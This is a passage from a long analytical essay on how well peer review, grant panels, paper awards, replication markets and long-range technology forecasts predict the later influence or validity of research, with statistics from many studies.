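Anyone aiming only for citations could still have improved on these decisions by favoring authors with strong publication records. At the same referee ratings, papers by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as papers by authors with none. Referees and editors evidently held productive authors to a higher standard. Card and DellaVigna asked economists whether productive authors' papers are over-cited, and the citation ratios the respondents preferred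 were only 2% below the real ones. So editors were giving up citations that economists considered deserved. The journals may have wanted to give newcomers a chance. That is a reasonable aim, but it will look like an error if their choices are scored as forecasts of influence.

Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals and reconstructed the history of 10,580 manuscripts. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to beat the median article in the journal that had rejected them, which seems to support the journals' decisions. But 78% of rejected papers moved to journals with a lower impact factor, where fewer people would see them, so the comparison favours the editors.

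In the same study, however, 9.2% of the rejected papers reached the top 10% by citations in the journal that finally published them. Chance would give 10%, so rejected papers were about as likely as other papers in those journals to be highly cited. The fairest comparison may be the one for papers resubmitted to a journal of similar standing, which received 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there that no journal had rejected. Rejection therefore predicted lower citations, but only weakly. The survey depended on authors' memories and candour. Only 24% of those surveyed replied, and at five journals with independent records the replies implied rejection rates well below the true ones.

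In sociology, referees' scores may not predict citations at all. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic of 167 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s, which found no significant relationship between referees' scores and later citations. The sample was small and included only accepted papers, but the researchers also read the reviews. None of the reviews discussed how often other researchers might cite the paper, and only about 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Most comments gave general impressions or addressed the soundness of the argument. These referees were not trying to forecast influence, so it is not surprising that their scores did not predict it.

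### Grant panels

A panel that judges grant applications has a harder job, because the research hasn't been done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each application to a committee of scientists from the same field. They consider its quality and, unlike many journal referees, its potential impact. Each application gets a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the NIH funds applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out.

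The largest study of these scores is by Li and Agha (2015), and Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces it with notes. It covers 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Li and Agha left out rejected applications because a grant itself helps a scientist publish, so including them would make the panels seem to have chosen well whatever they funded. To learn whether the panels added anything to what a reader could learn from the applicant's record, they compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution.

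After these adjustments, a score that was worse by one standard deviation, about 10 points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, compared with 19% before them. Most of the panels' information was therefore not in the applicant's record. The link was stronger for major successes, with the same difference in score associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents that cited the research.

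Panels were best at telling excellent applications from very good ones. Grants with the best scores, near 0, each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants scored near 10. The average grant produced about 0.05 such papers in total. There was almost no difference between grants scored 20 and those scored 30. Grants with better scores also did not produce fewer papers that hardly anyone cited. Cortes and Lawrence found roughly the reverse at NeurIPS, where reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. One reason may be that the weakest applications were never funded, so the grant data contain few true failures.

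Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They analysed only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations and predicted which grants would be above the median with an AUC of 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

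Most of the contrast between these studies disappears once their results are on the same scale, although readers have treated one as vindicating peer review and the other as debunking it. Clancy suspects that they differ because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes can dominate, and he prefers Li and Agha's approach, which uses proportional differences. That may explain some of the contrast.

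Before adjustment, each point of score was worth about 2% of a grant's citations. Among grants with scores of 20 or better, the standard deviation of the scores is about 5.6 points, so a typical difference between two such grants is worth about 11%. Other causes matter far more. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. If the counts are lognormal, that is a standard deviation of 1.26 on the logarithmic scale, which means grants commonly end up 3.5 times above or below the middle of the range. The correlation between score and citations should then be about

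(0.02 × 5.6) ÷ 1.26 = 0.09

Squaring this correlation shows that it explains 0.8% of the variation, and the corresponding AUC is 0.54. Fang and colleagues reported almost exactly the same figures. Groups of grants can therefore really differ on average even when the outcome of any single grant is almost entirely uncertain.

When an application scored 12 just makes the cutoff and one scored 14 just misses it, the result is close to a coin toss for the applicants. For the agency, the small advantage of choosing better scores adds up. If it could fund only half of the applications scored 20 or better, choosing the best-scored half would yield about 10% more citations than a lottery. Fang and colleagues recommend the lottery, or a choice based on the agency's priorities, because it would save reviewers' time. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for some grants. Neither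 study measured the cost of scoring, so it is unclear whether 10% more citations justifies it.

In studies of grants from the NIH's heart institute, review scores have mostly predicted results poorly. An early study of 1,492 grants found no correlation between a grant's score and the number of papers or citations it produced. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) examined 6,873 grants and counted the papers from each that were in the top 10% for their topic, type and year. Better-scored grants did produce more of these papers, but the scores predicted them barely better than chance (AUC 0.52).

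In the same study, better scores also went with bigger budgets, and the link between score and success disappeared when the researchers counted top papers per million dollars. Perhaps the money produced the extra papers. Li and Agha's main comparisons adjusted for the applicant's record but not for the size of the grant, so some of the skill they attributed to panels may be the effect of funding. Dividing by the budget could overcorrect, however. If the second million dollars usually buys fewer top papers than the first, large grants that produced as many per dollar as small ones must have been funding better projects.

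Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH, argue that no study of funded grants can test the panels fairly. The NIH funded 17% of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of those funded had scores of 30 or better, so range restriction is severe. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if the agency had strictly followed the scores. Officials had picked these because they saw promise in them, and often negotiated changes to the plan before releasing the money. A grant with a poor score may therefore do well because an official chose shrewdly or the project improved, so its success is weak evidence that the panel misjudged the original proposal. Li and Agha also saw signs of this. Among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, those with worse scores tended to have more citations.

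In 2009 the US government gave the NIH extra money to stimulate the economy, and the agency spent $1.7 billion of it on projects that it would normally have turned away. This made it possible to see how lower-ranked projects turned out. Clancy reports a comparison by Park, Lee and Kim, in which 7% of ordinary grants produced a paper among the 5% most cited, against 4% of the stimulus grants. Ordinary grants also led to 13% more papers. The panels had ranked the two groups in the right order, but a funder who did the opposite of what they advised would still have backed many successes. Lindner and Nakamura call for a cleaner test, which would fund applications chosen at random from the whole range of scores. That would mean spending public money on proposals that experts consider weak.

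### Best-paper awards

A best-paper committee judges finished research and can pick a single favourite, so its choices are closer to a list of flagged papers. The results depend heavily on which awards are examined.

Lee and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 award winners at *Human Factors* were in the more cited half of their year's papers, though the awards explained only about 1% of the variation in citation rates. Only one winner was its year's most cited paper. The journal published about 54 articles a year, so a random pick would be the top article about once in 54 tries, and one success in 30 is too few to show skill. One winner still had no citations after 27 years. The committee could tell good papers from weak ones but could not reliably find the best. The number of papers an author had published in the journal predicted citations to that author's most cited article better than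 the award did. It explained 13% of the variation, largely because more papers mean more chances of a highly cited one.

Computer science committees have done considerably better. *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"* (Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha, 2015) used citation data from one database for 12 conferences and from a second database for 17 others. A best paper had more citations than another paper from the same conference 72% of the time in the first set and 78% in the second (AUCs of 0.72 and 0.78). About 51% of best papers were in the top 10% of their conference by citations, a lift of 5, and 64% were in the top 20%.

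These are among the best results for any group of human judges, although the award itself may have brought the winners more readers. Wainer and colleagues tested for this by comparing papers from before and after 2010 and found no significant change, but that test would miss any publicity that helped winners equally in both periods. The study also didn't compare the committees with a simple baseline, such as choosing the paper with the best-known authors. According to Community Data Science's *Awards and citations at computing conferences*, an earlier and smaller analysis by Bartneck and Hu found similar citations for best papers, nominees and a random sample of other papers.

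One possible reason that computer science committees choose better than the *Human Factors* committee is that they care more about influence and less about careful method. Their conferences also cover fast-moving subjects in which a new technique can attract hundreds of citations within two years, while the committee's sense of what people want is still current. Neither study tested these explanations.

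### Tests of time

Many computing conferences also give a test-of-time award, usually to a paper about ten years old that has proved influential. Researchers can use these awards to compare what experts admired when a paper was new with what experts admired later, without relying on citations alone.

NeurIPS gave test-of-time awards to five papers from its 2012–2015 conferences, none of which had won a best-paper award when it was new. The five papers introduced AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning; word2vec, a way of representing words as lists of numbers; generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images; sequence-to-sequence learning, which transformed machine translation; and Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in pictures. NeurIPS accepted two of them in 2014, the year of its first experiment with two committees, but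 gave that year's top awards to a paper on drawing random samples and another on fast searching.

Five papers are too few to show that the award committees had no foresight. NeurIPS accepted about 400 papers a year in this period and gave top awards to two or three. Even if a paper with a top award were 20 times as likely as the average paper to win the test-of-time award later, each test-of-time winner would have had only about a 12% chance of having received a top award when it was published. The chance that none of the five had received one would be about even.

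Best-paper and test-of-time awards do overlap elsewhere. KDD, a leading data-mining conference, gave its 2003 best research paper award to a study of how to pick the people who will spread a product or idea most widely through a social network, and its 2005 award to one showing that networks grow denser as they expand. Both later won its test-of-time award. These examples come from looking at the winners, so they don't show how often best papers win the later award. Estimating that would require counting every best paper from a set of older conferences, including the forgotten ones. Even then, the two awards would not be fully independent, because the later committee can see which papers won the first time and may be reluctant to contradict the earlier committee or to honour the same authors twice.

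### Recommendations after publication

Some experts recommend papers just after publication. The best-known service for this in biology and medicine is H1 Connect, formerly F1000, whose recommendations Wu and colleagues used to test language models. Ludo Waltman and Rodrigo Costas compared its full database with citation records in 2014. About 2% of biomedical papers had been recommended, and more than 90% of the recommendations came within six months of publication, well before most citations.

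Papers recommended by experts who had read them tended to be cited more. But these recommendations correlated less strongly with citations than the journal's standing did.

A correlation across all papers is a harsh way to judge a service that flags so few of them. Suppose experts flag 2% of papers and half of those reach the top 5% by citations. Their precision would be 50% and their lift 10, better than nearly any method tested on old papers. Yet recall would be only 20%, and the correlation between being flagged and succeeding would be just 0.29, because the flags don't distinguish among the other 98%. Precision matters more than recall or correlation to a reader who wants ten papers worth an afternoon's reading.

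The recommendations also depend partly on the journal, because experts can only recommend papers they come across, and they come across more papers in famous journals. Adam Eyre-Walker and Nina Stoletzki (2013) found that two experts who rated the same published biomedical paper agreed only modestly, and that the journal's prestige appeared to influence both of them. Some recommenders also have purposes that citations won't reflect, such as pointing clinicians to a sound trial or warning colleagues about a useful but unglamorous method. To find out what expert reading adds, a study would have to hide the journal and the authors' names, ask the experts explicitly to forecast influence, and compare their picks with other papers from the same journal and month.

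## How often promising findings reach practical use

Researchers usually score the predictions of referees, editors and statistical models against citations, but people who fund medical research mostly want treatments that help patients. A cohort study can measure that outcome directly. It takes a group of findings that looked promising at a given time, follows all of them for years and counts how many led to a treatment.

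### A cohort of 101 promises

The best-known cohort comes from Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, describes how they chose them:

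1. They screened 25,190 articles for words such as "therapy", "prevention", "vaccine" and "clinical", and found 562 that used them.
2. They dropped reviews, editorials, news, articles on diagnosis or the mechanisms of disease, and any article whose abstract made no clear clinical promise.
3. They kept only technologies that were still experimental and that nobody had yet used in people for the promised purpose. This left 101.

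The articles' own authors had therefore done the flagging, and they had an interest in sounding hopeful. The researchers then looked for randomised controlled trials of each technology and for licences to use it in patients. These are the results up to October 2002, about 20 years after publication:

| Outcome | Number | Share of the 101 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19% to 36% |
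| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 12% to 28% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| In wide use | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |

The success in the last row was a class of drugs called angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure.

These shares measure precision. The study can't give a base rate or a lift, because nobody followed the other 25,089 articles. Whether five licences from 101 promises is a good record depends on what the unflagged articles led to. Some certainly led to treatments. In a commentary on the study, William Crowley pointed to articles in the same journals on cloning growth hormone and cytokines, proteins that carry signals between cells. These articles led to successful drugs, but the keyword search had missed them. Lovell-Badge adds that the search would also have missed Watson and Crick's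 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which promised no treatment.

Crowley also divided the one widely used treatment by all 25,000 articles and got 0.004%. Campaigners then quoted that figure as the share of animal experiments that benefit human health. Lovell-Badge objected that an article nobody followed up cannot count as a failure. He was writing for an organisation that defends animal research, but his objection holds either way.

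Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of progress. Technologies moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast (95% interval 3 to 19) when the original article had an author who worked for a company. A forecaster could have seen that affiliation on the day the article appeared. Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* (2004) that companies mostly develop research they have joined from the start and seldom pick up others' work. Companies may also choose to join projects that are already close to a product. In that case, industry involvement would still help a forecaster, but a funder could not improve a project's chances much by adding a company.

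The strength of early laboratory results may be a poorer guide to which findings reach practical use. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not.

### How long success takes

Some of the 101 technologies succeeded after the count ended. Lovell-Badge found that regulators had since approved eflornithine for sleeping sickness and two vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. He put the total at seven licensed technologies, or 6.9%, with at least two in wide use. This total may still be too low, because the study gave no details of the 74 technologies without a trial, so he could not check them.

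Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. If this is generally true, a forecaster can identify most failures well before the 20 years end. But the researchers could follow the untested technologies for only another 7 to 13 years, so they would have missed any human studies published after that.

The same team published a second study in *Science* in 2008, working backwards from successes. They took 32 treatments and preventive measures that at least one study from 1990 to 2004 with at least 1,000 citations had claimed to be effective, and looked for the first publication or patent that described how to prepare, isolate or synthesise each one. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the main result, a median delay of 24 years between the first description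 and the highly cited study. The middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first description of any drug in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

The blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) criticised the 1,000-citation threshold for favouring treatments for common or high-profile diseases. The list left out bone marrow transplants, antibody drugs for cancer and all gene tests. The dates also affected the result, because a drug first made in 1990 could qualify only if it became famous within 14 years, whereas vitamin E, available for many decades, could qualify after a very long delay.

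The study included only discoveries that had already won recognition, and most promising discoveries never do, so the 24-year median is not the expected wait for a new discovery. It suggests that a 20-year check will miss many eventual successes, although the two periods are not quite comparable because chemists may describe a substance long before anyone suggests a medical use for it.

### Drugs in clinical trials

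By the time a drug reaches human trials, a company or university has already invested in it and tested it in the laboratory. Phase I trials mainly check its safety, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it in larger groups of patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage from 2014 to 2023. Multiplying the rates for the remaining stages gives a drug's chance of approval from any point:

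| Stage the drug has reached | Passed this stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55% | 51% |
| Application to the regulator | 92% | 92% |

The base rate for approval can therefore be 6.7% or 51%, depending on where the count starts. The rate also varies by disease. Citeline, the data company that did the analysis, reports approval rates from Phase I of 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. A forecaster who picked blood-disease drugs at random would appear to have a lift of nearly 3 over the industry average, so a fair baseline has to come from the same disease area.

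Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of success without waiting for one group of drugs to finish. But the resulting 6.7% is not the success rate of any actual group of drugs, because most of those in Phase III during this period had entered Phase I years earlier, when conditions were different. Phase I success in particular fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest three years. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies using biological markers to abandon weak drugs sooner. That alone should have raised success rates in later trials, but the rates in Phases II and III fell as well.

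Success rates have been low for decades. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published studies covering 1963 onwards and found that about 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed, with the worst rates in the 2000s and 2010s. Some of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, but they took the failure rates from other people's work. Estimates for similar years still differ, partly because they use different data. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used records of more than 21,000 compounds and warned that earlier estimates came from fairly small samples in databases curated by the industry.

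Approval is also an easier standard than wide use. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved from 2004 to 2011, and only 49% ranked at least once among the 3,000 most successful products within ten years. Applying that share to the 6.7% suggests that about 3% of drugs entering Phase I achieve even modest commercial success. Sales can understate the value of some of these drugs, since a treatment for a rare disease may help a small number of patients a great deal.

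### Cohorts that have not finished

Censoring makes recent cohorts look less successful than they will turn out to be, because many of their members are still in development. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* counted 261 US trials that gave a cancer drug to people for the first time between 2007 and 2017. The drugs in 27 of the trials had won approval, those in 7 had been withdrawn, and those in the other 227 were still in development or had an unknown status.

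The success rate is 10% if every unresolved case counts as a failure, and 79% (27 of 34) if unresolved cases are left out. The 10% figure is too low if any of the remaining drugs win approval. The 79% figure is probably much too high, because companies often abandon a failing drug without formally withdrawing it. The true rate is likely to be far closer to 10%, but this count alone isn't enough to establish it.

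Dropping the newest cases reduces the bias. *Improving translatability of preclinical studies for neuromuscular disorders* reports on a committee that advises teams developing treatments for muscle and nerve diseases. Of the programmes that sought its advice before any human testing, 30% had reached a clinical trial by 2019. Among those submitted by spring 2017, which had about two years or more to progress, the share was 45%.

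Drugs discovered with the help of AI present the same difficulty. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 75 had entered trials since 2015 and 67 were still in trials in 2023. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, a substantially higher rate than for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II, the AI-enabled drugs did about as well as other drugs, and too few had completed Phase III to analyse.

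If the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I at 75% and every later stage at Citeline's average rates, about 10.6% would win approval, compared with 6.7% for all drugs. This estimate assumes that later failures don't cancel out the early advantage. Most of these drugs act on biological targets that researchers already knew, which may make them more likely to pass Phase I whether or not AI designed them.

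### Famous findings that later failed

A medical finding can also become famous and turn out to be wrong. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had each received more than 1,000 citations by August 2004. He compared them with later studies that were at least as large and had a similar or better design. Of 49 highly cited studies, 45 had claimed that a treatment or preventive measure worked:

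| What later studies found | Number of the 45 claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A similar benefit | 20 | 44% |
| A smaller benefit | 7 | 16% |
| No support for the claimed benefit | 7 | 16% |
| No adequate later study | 11 | 24% |

Later work had therefore contradicted or weakened 14 of the 34 properly retested claims, or 41%. The share among all 45 could be from 31% to 56%, depending on how the 11 claims that nobody had retested would hold up.

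A study's design predicted whether its claim would hold up much better than its citation count did. Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 claims from non-randomised studies, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials. Ioannidis also compared the highly cited studies with a matched group of less cited ones and found no significant difference in how many claims failed.

In the 2008 study of delays, slow recognition was another warning sign. The median delay was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later research contradicted or reduced, and 17 years for the others. Several of the failures were old substances such as vitamin E and oestrogen, for which non-randomised studies in the 1990s had claimed implausibly large survival benefits. The researchers advised extra caution when someone claims a large new benefit for an old treatment. The study covered only 32 treatments,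 so a long delay is better taken as a reason to look closely than as a rule.

In one extreme case, *Nature* announced on its cover in 1994 that scientists had found the gene for osteoporosis, which weakens bones. The original study, of a few hundred people, claimed that variants of one gene explained 75% of the inherited differences in bone density. A later study about 100 times larger found that they explained less than 1%. Ioannidis wrote in a 2006 essay that the original paper had by then been cited more than 1,000 times. A forecaster who predicted in 1994 that the paper would be influential would have been correct, even though its main claim was wrong.

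In the social sciences, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, which would produce papers that are both widely cited and unreliable.

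That explanation is plausible, but the citation gap may not hold generally. Citation counts are so unequal that a few famous papers can create a large average difference in a sample of 80, and Dougherty and Horne's larger study found no consistent link between citations and replication. Together, the two studies suggest that citation counts are of very little use for predicting whether a finding will replicate.

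### Forecasting replication

Researchers can better predict whether a finding will replicate by asking other researchers. In a replication market, participants trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance of replication. In a survey, each participant estimates the probability directly, and the forecast is the average of their estimates.

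Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of four forecasting projects covering 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction that a finding would replicate, prediction markets were right for 73% of the findings, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 80%. About half of the findings replicated, so giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey averages, which suggests that the markets added little accuracy for their extra cost and effort.

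Original findings that only just reached statistical significance were also less likely to replicate than those with very strong evidence. Anyone can see the strength of the evidence in the paper, so it makes a natural baseline for measuring how much the traders' forecasts add.

More recent work has brought in computer programs. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose first author uses a pseudonym, describes six markets that ran for 12 hours each in April 2023. In these markets, 97 researchers traded alongside automated agents trained on 402 earlier replication outcomes. They forecast 30 outcomes that were still unpublished, five in each of six fields.

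Markets that mixed people and agents did at least as well as markets with agents alone, but 30 findings are very few for comparing forecasters. Only three of the six fields also had a market with people alone, so comparisons with people-only markets rest on 15 findings. With five findings per field, one changed outcome would move a market's accuracy within a field by 20 percentage points.

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs large replication projects, began a public contest in 2025 for automated forecasts of whether a claim will hold up in new data. Tyner announced the results of the third round in August 2026, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. With three rounds in little more than a year, entrants can learn from their mistakes and try again, while the 2018 papers that DELPHI picked in 2021 still have no published check.

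### Why replication is easier to score

Replication projects produce outcomes quickly because a team chooses the claims, decides in advance how to test them and collects the data on a schedule, whereas influence accumulates over years through the choices of thousands of other people. Such a project also tests both the claims that forecasters favoured and those they doubted, so it can measure the base rate and count the successes that forecasters missed. The study of 101 promises could do neither, because it followed only the flagged articles.

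About half of the claims succeed, so nearly every forecast helps to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and around 100 claims were enough to show that the markets had skill. The same number of forecasts of a rare outcome, such as a major prize, would provide much less evidence of skill. Publishing a forecast is also less likely to change the result, because extra attention to a paper can't easily change how a new sample of people behaves in an experiment.

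Replication is still a noisy test of whether a finding is true. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study needs about 120 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but about 780 for one of 0.10. A replication large enough to detect the original effect can therefore easily miss a real but smaller one.

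In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested the project's thirteen criteria on simulated data and found that, at typical sample sizes, none could reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to tell. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of the real pairs of studies.

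This noise limits how good a forecaster can appear. Suppose 60% of claims are true, each replication has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and a false claim passes 2.5% of the time by luck. Then the share of claims that replicate is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 49%

which is about the rate that large projects find. A forecaster who knew exactly which claims were true would be right about the replications only

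0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.975 = 87%

of the time. Against that ceiling, the markets' 73% is better than it first appears.

Replication projects also leave out claims that are hard to retest. The project that tested 164 papers drew on a pool of 3,900, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. A survey experiment is much easier to repeat than a study that followed families for 20 years, so forecasting skill measured on survey experiments may not carry over to long-term studies.

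It may carry over even less to practical use. Ioannidis argues in his 2006 essay that the credibility of findings, their replication and their translation into treatments are only modestly correlated. A market could in principle cover treatments too, but a contract on whether a new laboratory finding will lead to a licensed drug would tie up traders' money for 20 years or more.

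## What long-range forecasts in other fields have shown

People have been forecasting technology and world politics for much longer than they have been forecasting which papers will matter, and some forecasts made 20 to 33 years ahead can now be checked. They are indirect evidence on whether anyone can predict the influence of research decades ahead. How relevant they are depends on which questions the forecasters answered and what the scorers counted as success.

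### Why old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants whose results may take decades to appear, so it wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that could answer this and concluded that they teach little, for seven reasons:

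1. Many are too vague to score.
2. Some precise ones are impossible to check, because nobody kept the data.
3. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were.
4. There is usually no simple baseline for comparison.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.
6. Few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others.
7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts a funder makes today.

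One of the precise forecasts in the review, from 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high. A vague one, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A farmer planning tomorrow's harvest and an airline planning next week's flights could reasonably give different answers.

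Another 1980 forecast, that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, was precise but still hard to check. The researchers who tried found two sources, neither with figures for 2000 itself, and had to estimate. They were working on *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy had commissioned and which set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from, partly because the study's model of random guessing did not convince him.

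An outsider can often build a baseline for forecasts of research influence years later, because citation databases track the papers a forecaster passed over as well as the ones the forecaster picked. Building a baseline for a list of inventions is much harder, because there is no register of everything a forecaster could have named in 1964.

### Hit rates for technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and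 satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that this share would come true, although the wording leaves room for doubt. If he is right, they were badly overconfident, because 45% of the innovations happened. Giving each one a 92.5% chance produces a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

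Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts most often came true eventually. Experts therefore seemed better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods seemed better for predicting when.

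Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to assess, giving partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

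This score has no baseline, and several choices made it easier to reach. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters didn't mention, so the score resembles precision and leaves recall unknown. Some statements on the list even contradict each other, with one source predicting that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air vehicles and two others predicting an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Some statements came from the Army's own planning project, and the Army could help make those come true by funding the technology.

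Kott and Perconti also removed conditions from forecasts before scoring them. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be possible by 2020 given enough progress elsewhere, they scored the claim that it would exist by 2020. This is harsh on a careful forecaster, but keeping the condition can be too generous. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, discusses a 1990 forecast that Europe would return to instability if the NATO alliance dissolved. Poast calls the forecast quite accurate, but it would be more correct to call it untested, because NATO expanded instead. A claim that a discovery will lead to a treatment if someone funds the next stage also goes untested if no one does.

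Kott and Perconti also describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. They were right about 13, but with so few scenarios the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 87%, so chance could explain the result.

| Study | Horizon | What counted as a success | Success rate |
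|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Experts on average judged that it had happened | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 years | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | It happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 years | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | It happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |

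The gap between 14% and 76% is at least partly due to different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues required an event to fall within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 would have had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it had appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. The drop from 38% to 14% is harder to explain this way, because the 30% rule gives long-range forecasts more room for error, about six years either way at a 20-year horizon compared with 18 months at a five-year horizon.

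Citation forecasts usually have a fixed deadline, so forecasters have to be right about timing as well as importance. If experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when, scoring their forecasts against ten-year citation counts will underestimate how much they know.

The studies agree more on which technologies are easiest to forecast. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Albright suggests that the trends toward cheaper and more powerful computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them.

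This fits the success of Klavans and colleagues, who also relied heavily on existing growth to predict which research topics would grow. It is less encouraging for anyone judging a new paper, which has no trend to extend.

### A kinder reading of past futurists

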